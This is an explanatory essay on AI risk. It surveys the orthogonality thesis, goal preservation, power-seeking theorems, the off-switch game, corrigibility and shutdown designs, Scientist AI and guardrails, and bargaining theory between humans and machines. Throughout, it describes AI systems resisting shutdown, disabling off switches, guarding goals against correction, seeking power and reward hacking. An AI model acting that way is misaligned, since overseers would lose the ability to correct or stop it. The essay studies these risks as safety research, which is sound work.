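Machine A goes through a dangerous stage that passes. Machine B behaves better in every period than in the one before, but its expected harm still rises twentyfold because its power grows by a larger factor than its chance of doing harm shrinks. Between the middle and late periods, power rises tenfold, so expected harm falls only if the chance drops to less than a tenth of what it was. Machine A's chance drops to a hundredth of its earlier value, while Machine B's drops only to two fifths.

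Counting incidents would be misleading here, because Machine B has the better record on average but is the more dangerous machine by the end. If the periods are independent, the chance of at least one incident across all three is about 19 per cent for Machine A and 16 per cent for Machine B.

A machine's power to kill has a limit, because it cannot kill more than everybody. Once a machine reached that limit, a falling chance of catastrophe would finally reduce the expected harm. But even a small chance adds up if it stays constant. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century. The danger passes only if something keeps lowering the yearly chance towards zero.

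### Would a rational machine discover morality?

Moral knowledge might make a hostile machine peaceful. According to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, a machine that is better than people at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and if people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so can the machine. It ought to notice, for example, that filling the universe with paperclips is not worthwhile.

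The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a superintelligence could in principle use to count grains of sand or make paperclips. He allows minor exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

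The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate action by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them. It might also be a superb planner that lacks whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

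If the orthogonality thesis is true, a hostile machine need not become peaceful as it grows more intelligent. But the thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that an intelligent machine is likely to be hostile. It is equally compatible with a kind superintelligence and a cruel one, which also undermines the idea that machine intelligence must be violent.

A more modest form of the moral argument is that intelligence and morality tend to develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton points to psychopaths, who have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, and suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a highly intelligent system would usually acquire moral abilities too.

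Dung answers both versions in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the journal paper behind his blog post. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in following them. If it wanted only paperclips, it could examine that goal and still have no motive to give it up.

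Dung uses reinforcement learning to argue against the idea that good goals come by default. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points, instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung admits that a system able to handle a wide range of real tasks might need a narrower range of rewards, which would limit its possible goals. That possibility is probably the best remaining hope for moral convergence. Language models give it a little support, since they learn many of their abilities from human writing, which is full of moral judgements. But the model whose protections Zhan and colleagues removed remained about as useful for ordinary tasks, which suggests that ability and restraint are not closely linked.

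Olle Häggström, a mathematician, has examined a more philosophical route from intelligence to goodness. It needs three premises:

- Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
- An intelligent enough mind can know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

Together these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. Each has respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

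Dung grants the premises but rejects the conclusion. He takes internalism to be a claim about when we may call something a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but feels no pull to follow any of it. A strict internalist would say that the professor's statements are not sincere moral judgements, but such a professor could still exist. Similarly, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had not really made a moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

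Somebody could also build a malicious machine on purpose. Yampolskiy considers this the strongest argument against dismissing AI risk, because fixing design mistakes would not stop a person who wants the machine to do harm. Greater intelligence would have to make a machine peaceful even if its designer had tried to keep it hostile, and not only if it had become hostile by chance.

### Would it keep the goals it started with?

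A hostile machine might stay hostile as it grew more intelligent. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. If a machine that wants paperclips lets its developers turn it into one that wants peace, it can expect fewer paperclips. People's goals often change as they grow older, and teenagers can do little to stop this, but a machine that understood its own training might be able to keep its goals from changing.

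Any sensible agent revises its plans as it learns, and Bostrom describes situations in which an agent would change even its final goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. It might have reason to satisfy other agents' preferences about its goals. It might already want to become compassionate. Or storing part of its goals might take more memory than that part is worth.

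Promise-keeping is the most hopeful of these, since it gives a selfish machine a reason to become trustworthy. But the machine would have that reason only if it wanted something from the other side, and a superintelligence might not want anything from people that it could not take. The wish to become compassionate is a promising goal, but somebody would have to give it to the machine.

One objection is that people reconsider even their deepest goals. Dung suggests that a machine's final goals correspond instead to basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This isn't fully convincing, because hunger strikers override the drive for food, and many people care more about a religion or a child than about eating. His stronger reply is that training may fix a machine's goals separately from its reasoning in a way that has no parallel in people, so human changes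 of heart are a poor guide to what a machine would do.

A machine's tendency to preserve its goals would protect good goals as well as bad ones, so the goals it has when it becomes able to defend them matter most. A violent stage that ended before then might have no lasting effect, but one still under way might become permanent.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares consider it fairly likely that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many shallow drives. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's AI to a squirrel. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming, because an urge to hoard was easier to evolve than a brain that could plan for the cold. Beavers, similarly, plug holes when they hear running water but ignore leaks they can see. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training likewise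 strengthens whatever mechanism produces useful behaviour soonest, and that it has already given chatbots something like an urge to flatter their users.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think the machine would not outgrow its drives. It would keep a jumble of goals descended from them, as humans kept a taste for sugar. Sweetness was a good guide to nutritious food until people learned to make sweets. In the same way, more intelligence would give a machine new ways to satisfy its drives, and these could take it further from what its developers wanted. They think people would die as a side effect of the machine pursuing something that looks pointless to us, not because it hated anyone.

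The analogy with evolution omits developers' ability to test a system for unwanted urges and plan corrections. Evolution had no such process for squirrels. Developers can correct a shallow drive while a system is weak, if they notice it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model within days. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that no method of growing a mind will go smoothly, and that the squirrel is only one example of how it might go wrong. Their reply is a reason to expect trouble, but it does not establish that the trouble must end in extinction.

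### Do more capable models fail more consistently?

Most of these arguments assume that a capable machine pursues its goals steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models become steadier as they improve. They asked a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. Variance is the part that changes between attempts, as when a model picks a different option each time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when every mistake is inconsistent. If a machine were systematically pursuing a wrong goal, most of its error would be bias.

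The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate.

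Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models did better, and their bias shrank faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

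Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This counts somewhat against the idea that machines will become ever more single-minded enemies. Accidents can still kill people, though, and they do more damage when the machine is more powerful. The researchers found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. They point out that this seldom works for actions in the world, because an irreversible action can't be averaged with a better one.

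Incoherence is also measured as a share of total error, so it can rise even while both consistent and scattered errors fall. If a model's total error fell from 10 to 1 while the incoherent share rose from 50 to 80 per cent, its consistent error would drop from 5 to 0.2 and its scattered error from 5 to 0.8. Bias in these tests doesn't amount to hostility either, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may simply be bad at chemistry. The models tested date from 2025, so the trend may not hold for the much more capable ones that have followed.

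The most important limit, which the researchers describe themselves, is that their tasks had correct answers and, they believe, training objectives that matched what the designers wanted. If an objective were wrong, they worry that the balance would reverse. A more capable model would make fewer random mistakes and learn its objective more exactly, so most of the remaining error would come from the objective, and the model would do the wrong thing more consistently.

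## Do most goals bring a capable machine into conflict with people, and can goals be designed not to?

Many goals would give a capable machine a reason to resist shutdown or to take resources that people need. Whether it acted on that reason would depend on what else it valued and on how its developers built it, so conflict is a risk and not a necessary stage. Researchers have proposed several designs that would remove or outweigh that reason. A few have mathematical models behind them or have passed small tests, but nobody has shown that any works on a machine more capable than its supervisors.

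### Why different goals lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. It would do so because a robot that is off wins no games and more computers help it find better moves, and it would not need to hate anyone or fear death. Omohundro used the word "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so even this early version of the argument describes a default that designers could change.

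Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones. He listed surviving, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. If a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals (the orthogonality thesis), its makers could easily give it a goal that leaves people out. People would then matter to it because they might switch it off and because they use land, energy and materials that it could use. Bostrom concluded that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent.

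The argument is strongest for goals that a machine can never finish. A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes the opposite case, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to invent new technology or stockpile resources would delay the milk. But limited goals can still be dangerous. Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, and might keep taking resources to check.

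### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a fixed number of states, and a reward function assigns each state a number. The agent always takes the actions that earn the most reward. They studied what such agents tend to do when their reward function is unknown.

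Suppose a machine stands at a fork. One branch leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a room from which the machine can choose any of three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, so in the long run only the reward there matters. If we draw the rewards for the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The machine therefore does better by staying on for 3 reward functions in 4. If the room led to 99 end states instead of three, it would do better by staying on for 99 in 100.

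The theorems do not require independent rewards. For any reward function, Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 to the four end states, and shutdown gets the 9 in six of them. They prove that, in environments with the right kind of symmetry, at least as many shuffles favour the branch with more options as favour the branch with fewer. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

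They also give a definition of power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values a reward that comes one step later. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

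Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on a final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions it is therefore best not to die straight away, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score. This counts against Simon's view that a machine would try to preserve itself only if someone had programmed it to.

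Power is not always worth seeking, however. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a place that leads to three end states or take a more direct route to two of them. Going to the first place gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct route is best for two thirds of reward functions, because an agent that already knows which end state it wants has little use for extra options.

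The theorems apply to agents that behave perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave perfectly, that most real tasks hide some information, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than random ones. Most importantly for the question of violence, they suspect but have not proved that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

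### From useful to likely

An agent may be unlikely to pursue something even if it would be useful. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time. He therefore asks how a superintelligence would choose if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. He proves that, in any single choice between two acts, such a superintelligence is equally likely to prefer either one.

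This seems to contradict the small case, where the machine stays on three times out of four, but there the machine picks the end state itself. If chance sent it to one of the three states beyond the room, it would compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward of those three. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown would then be better half the time. So the machine goes to the room because it can choose there, not because it values staying alive.

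Gallow finds biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards acts that leave less to chance, and towards keeping one's present desires. But he finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. A highly disruptive machine might leave less to chance by destroying itself. The biases can also be modest. In an illustration with three possible acts, the machine chooses the most favoured about 38 per cent of the time and the least favoured about 29 per cent. The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

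The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the theorems more directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to them, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The machine can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If the small case had 97 Dreamland states and three states outside, a random reward function would favour Dreamland 97 times in 100. The theorems' reasoning would then imply that we could make most machines safe by telling them about Dreamland.

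That seems too easy, presumably because a machine would treat one kind of sheep-counting as much the same as another. But if so, we cannot predict what a machine will do, including how it will respond to shutdown, by counting the states open to it. A machine whose goal was paperclips would score every state in Dreamland zero, however many there were. The danger therefore comes from goals about the outside world, and we can learn little from the theorems about how likely a machine is to have one.

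Unfortunately, developers want machines with goals about the outside world, because those are the useful ones. We don't need a theorem to predict that a machine that runs a business or designs drugs will find money and computers useful. Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but he denies that this makes agents likely to pursue it, let alone to pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on foreigners' welfare. States also hold back because their competitors can retaliate, whereas a superintelligence might have only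 its values to restrain it.

Thorstad is fairly hopeful about those values. He discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that developers no longer have to write a goal as one crude instruction and hope that the machine fills in the rest correctly. But, as with Kohlberg's dilemmas, a model that gives a good answer may still behave badly.

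### Models without a single goal

Amodei objects, on different grounds, that the argument tacitly assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He reports that research at Anthropic has found models to be far more psychologically complex. In pretraining, they pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing. Post-training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that it does not have to work out the means from the goal alone.

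This weakens the step from "power would be useful" to "the model will seek power". A person who takes a job in a bakery wants the bread to sell but rarely considers seizing the flour supply. If a model has learned from people how a job is normally done, it may never generate most of the strategies that would in theory serve its goal. But developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards results and could push models back towards the single-minded agent the theory describes. The persona account describes the models of early 2026 and may fit later ones less well.

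Amodei replaces the pessimistic argument with a milder one. He argues that some of the strange behaviours that training produces will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, a behaviour with all three traits could threaten individuals at first and eventually humanity. A model might conclude, for instance, that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is playing a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals.

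Amodei's version is harder to refute than the original because it does not depend on any one story about how things go wrong. For the same reason, it predicts less, leaving open how often such behaviour would appear and at what stage of development. It also gives no reason to think the behaviour would go away by itself, since a model would not necessarily outgrow a delusion or a cruel personality. But under this version developers could still prevent the trouble by finding the behaviour and correcting it, which is much easier if the model lets them.

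### A machine that is unsure what people want

An off switch would help only if the machine left it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can disable the switch and act at once. It can tell a person its plan and wait for them to allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is not sure what that is.

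Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and switching the machine off is worth 0. The person knows the action's actual value and decides correctly.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (70%) | If the action is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

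The robot does best by deferring to the person, who lets it go ahead when the action is good and stops it when the action is bad. This saves an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person knows whether the action is good and it loses nothing by letting them decide.

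Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

Deferring is worth more than the 4 points for acting at once only if e is below 0.3. If the person errs 20 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5, so the robot still waits. If the person errs 40 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 3, and the robot does better to disable the switch. The threshold is 0.3 because the robot would itself be wrong 30 per cent of the time if it simply went ahead. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that expects to do good defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it does.

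If the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by asking, and asking makes it worse off if there is any chance that the person will wrongly switch it off. Sometimes we would want it to ignore the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might mistakenly judge all of us to be as incapable as toddlers.

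In this model the off switch is most secure early on, while the machine is still unsure what people want, which complicates the idea that machines will become safer as they mature. As the machine learns more about people's wishes, it has less reason to defer to them. If the robot in the example became 95 per cent sure that its action was good, it would stop deferring to anyone who erred more than 5 per cent of the time. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It does no harm if the machine has learned people's wishes correctly, but if it has confidently learned the wrong ones, it will resist correction when people most need to correct it.

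Designers could make the machine more willing to defer by keeping it artificially uncertain, but it would become less helpful. In their simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch and study the question for itself before deciding.

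Their model of human error is more favorable to people than the fixed rate e, because it assumes they are less likely to err when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds the possibility that the person and the machine may not see the same things. For example, a machine might close a road because it alone knows that a bridge is about to collapse. A driver stuck in the resulting traffic might reason perfectly, conclude that the machine is broken, and press the switch. A machine with private information can therefore have grounds to avoid shutdown even when its supervisor is not foolish, and a superintelligence would have a great deal of such information.

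These results are about a mathematical game that developers do not train today's leading language models to play. Researchers have built small systems on the broader idea that a machine should learn its goal from the person it helps. In 2025, for example, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant in the video game Minecraft that worked out what a player was trying to build and helped build it. This is evidence that a machine can be useful while unsure of its goal, but the experiment did not test whether a powerful machine would leave its off switch alone.

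### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea to the research literature in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a machine that tolerates correction, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or at least reports any broken safety measures, and makes sure that any new machines it builds are corrigible too. It should do all this even if the programmers have given it the wrong goal. The robot in the off-switch game does not meet this standard, because it defers only as long as it thinks deferring serves the person.

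An obvious method is to reward the machine for shutting down. Suppose it expects its normal work to be worth 100 points and shutdown to be worth nothing. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and would give up almost 100 points to do so. If the designers award it 150 points for shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its supervisors. Soares and colleagues examined an award of exactly 100 points, which gives the machine no reason to prefer either outcome.

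A machine that is indifferent to whether people press the button has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's cable blocked a shortcut worth one extra point, the machine would cut the cable. If it built a second machine to help with its work, it would have no reason to give that machine a button. Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their requirements and presented the problem as unsolved.

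In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, never tries to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. The theorems show that agents whose preferences meet some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even if they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley also showed that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button. An agent needs this kind of patience to do long projects well.

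Theorems of this kind also suggest possible solutions, because a designer can drop one of their conditions. Thornley proposes dropping the condition that the agent ranks all its options. Many people have no preference between a career in music and one in law, and a slightly higher salary in law would not change that. Thornley wants an agent to lack a preference in the same way between being shut down early and being shut down late. It would still prefer doing its job well to doing it badly over any given length of time, but it would not give anything up to delay its shutdown.

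Thornley and colleagues tested this in 2024 on simple agents that moved around small grids collecting coins. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. Training gave an agent less reward if it kept choosing the same length of run over a series of attempts, so it learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins efficiently. The method worked on the grids, but to settle the matter it would have to work on a far more capable system, and the lack of preference between shorter and longer runs would have to survive later training that rewards finishing long tasks. The method also does not stop a machine from damaging the button by accident.

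### Machines that predict instead of act

Another approach is to build a machine with no goals in the world. Özkural (2014), an early critic of Omohundro's argument, objected in *Godseed* that it covers only some designs. He wrote that a program that answers questions is passive and has no goal apart from giving the correct answer. He also suggested limiting a machine's autonomy and giving it goals that it can finish. He dismissed as science fiction the worry that a politician might ask such a program how to win an election and receive disastrous advice.

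Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take that sort of worry more seriously in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and his co-authors propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. The system would not imitate people, try to please them, or take actions of its own.

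Even a system that only makes predictions can change the world, because people react to predictions. A forecast that a candidate will win may help the candidate win, and a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make forecasts that come true because they are published. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by keeping the training objective separate from real-world events. They would also have the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect events. It would keep no memory between questions, so that a plan could not develop across them.

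They expect Scientist AI to speed up research, help people build smarter systems more safely, and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The limit on acceptable risk would have to be very strict. If an agent took 100,000 actions a day and each carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the daily chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 per cent.

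If the design works, it removes the instrumental reasons for conflict, because a system that has no goals has no reason to seek power. Bengio and colleagues also argue that it would become safer with more computing power, since its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. This assumes that the system gets close enough to that solution in practice, and that no agent develops inside it along the way. It also assumes that people will not turn the predictor into an agent, which they could easily do by repeatedly asking which action was most likely to achieve their aim and connecting the answers to a computer that carried them out.

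The paper is a research plan and does not report a working system. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, but no one has publicly reported testing a complete Scientist AI against a highly capable agent. The leading companies are still building agents, so Scientist AI's most important use over the next few years is probably as a guardrail.

### Built-in guardrails and maternal instincts

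Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accepts that machines will act but wants to limit the goals they can pursue. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that uses an internal model of the world to predict the results of possible plans and carries out the plan with the lowest "cost". Some costs would come from the task, while others would be permanent, so the machine could not change them by learning. LeCun calls the general approach objective-driven AI and compares the permanent costs, or guardrails, to animal instincts.

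Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen and chooses the route with the lowest penalty, defined as the number of minutes it takes plus 1,000 times the probability of injuring somebody. A dash through a group of children takes two minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of causing an injury, so its penalty is 2 + 10 = 12. A detour takes five minutes and has no chance of causing an injury, so its penalty is 5, and the robot takes the detour. But if the robot's model of the world wrongly put the dash's chance of injury at 0.1 per cent, the robot would calculate a penalty of only 3 for the dash and choose it instead.

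The guardrail therefore depends on the machine predicting harm accurately. It also depends on designers defining harm without leaving loopholes, which Bengio and colleagues compare to writing laws that nobody can get around. A capable planner searches through so many plans that it will tend to find ones that score well because of a mistake in the definition. Where the definition and the predictions are good, LeCun's design has an advantage over training a language model to behave well, because the machine checks every plan against the guardrail before it acts.

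Developers have built and tested parts of the design. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video to predict what happens next, and used it to plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. The arm's goal was to make the scene match a picture, and the tests did not cover permanent guardrails. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that is developing such models. Nobody has publicly shown that the guardrails would hold against a planner clever enough to look for ways around them.

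Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI system would soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control, which is the instrumental convergence thesis in brief. He proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts, because the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He argued that a machine that cared about people like this would not want them to die, and so would not want to lose the instinct.

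The proposal reverses the comparison between machines and growing children by making the machine the parent and humanity the child. It would protect people even after they had lost the ability to switch the machine off, which none of the shutdown designs can do. LeCun responded that Hinton was describing a simpler version of objective-driven AI, and named empathy and submission to humans among the guardrails he would build in. But mothers do not submit much to their children. A good mother takes the scissors away even if the child objects, and she would not let a two-year-old decide whether she lives. A maternal superintelligence might keep people safe and well fed while overruling them on everything important, and if it was mistaken about their welfare, they would have no way to correct it.

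The instinct would also need a cause. Human mothers are influenced by hormones, evolution and neighbours who would notice if they neglected a baby. In 2014 Özkural suggested, as an untested hypothesis, that robots might learn to form attachments as a social instinct. Hinton said that researchers should be working on the instinct, but that he did not know how to build it. Developers can already train a model to talk in a caring way, but Hinton's proposal requires care that lasts when the machine no longer needs people's approval, and nobody has yet built or tested that.

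## Must humans and machines fight before they reach a settlement?

Humans and machines need not fight before they reach a settlement, even if their aims conflict. Fighting does damage, so people and a machine that wanted the same resources would usually both do better by dividing them. A deal is hardest to reach when one side is about to become much stronger and cannot credibly promise to show restraint afterwards, as may well be true of AI. Such conditions make conflict more likely, but people can change some of them.

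### Why enemies usually do better with a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen, given that both sides would gain by agreeing on the likely result in advance and keeping what the fighting would have destroyed. In his example, two states have $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each state more than $30 is better for both than war.

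More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

p − cA < x < p + cB.

The range of possible deals is as wide as the combined losses that fighting would cause the two sides, so a more destructive war would widen it. The two sides can reach a deal without liking each other or being equally strong, though a weak side gets a poor one. A weak side may also agree only because the other threatens war. That is coercion even though nobody dies, so avoiding war does not always mean avoiding violence.

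Fearon gives three reasons why rational sides might fail to reach a deal, one of which is private information. If both sides are sure of winning the $100, each thinks war is worth $80 after costs, and no split can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia thought. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had said so, and offering proof might have revealed Japan's plans.

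Two sides may also fight because what they want, such as a throne, is hard to divide. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because the sides can pay compensation, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done for construction contracts.

The last is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it later. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Meeting every day does not help, because whoever gets shot cannot retaliate the next day.

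The gunslingers' problem depends on how much a side gains by attacking first. Suppose a side wins 80 per cent of the time if it attacks and 30 per cent if it defends. A split is then safe from a surprise attack only if the damage war would do to the two sides adds up to more than half the value of the stake. Fearon thinks such large advantages are rare between states, but a machine that could copy itself widely before anyone noticed might have one.

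*The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, adds a fourth reason, the cost of peace. If two sides must stay heavily armed forever to deter each other, one war may look cheaper. People who had to guard a hostile machine indefinitely might reason the same way.

### When one side is about to become stronger

Suppose people and a machine are dividing computing power worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. A war today would decide who gets it on both days, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting. A war tomorrow would decide only who gets tomorrow's share, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. People would win a war today with probability 0.8, so war today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to them and 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the machine.

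Now suppose the machine will improve overnight, so people's chance of winning falls to 0.2. Tomorrow the machine could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it would not accept less than 0.7 in a deal, and people would get at most 0.3. Even if the machine gave up everything today, people would get at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 from peace. This is less than the 1.4 they could expect from attacking today, so they attack.

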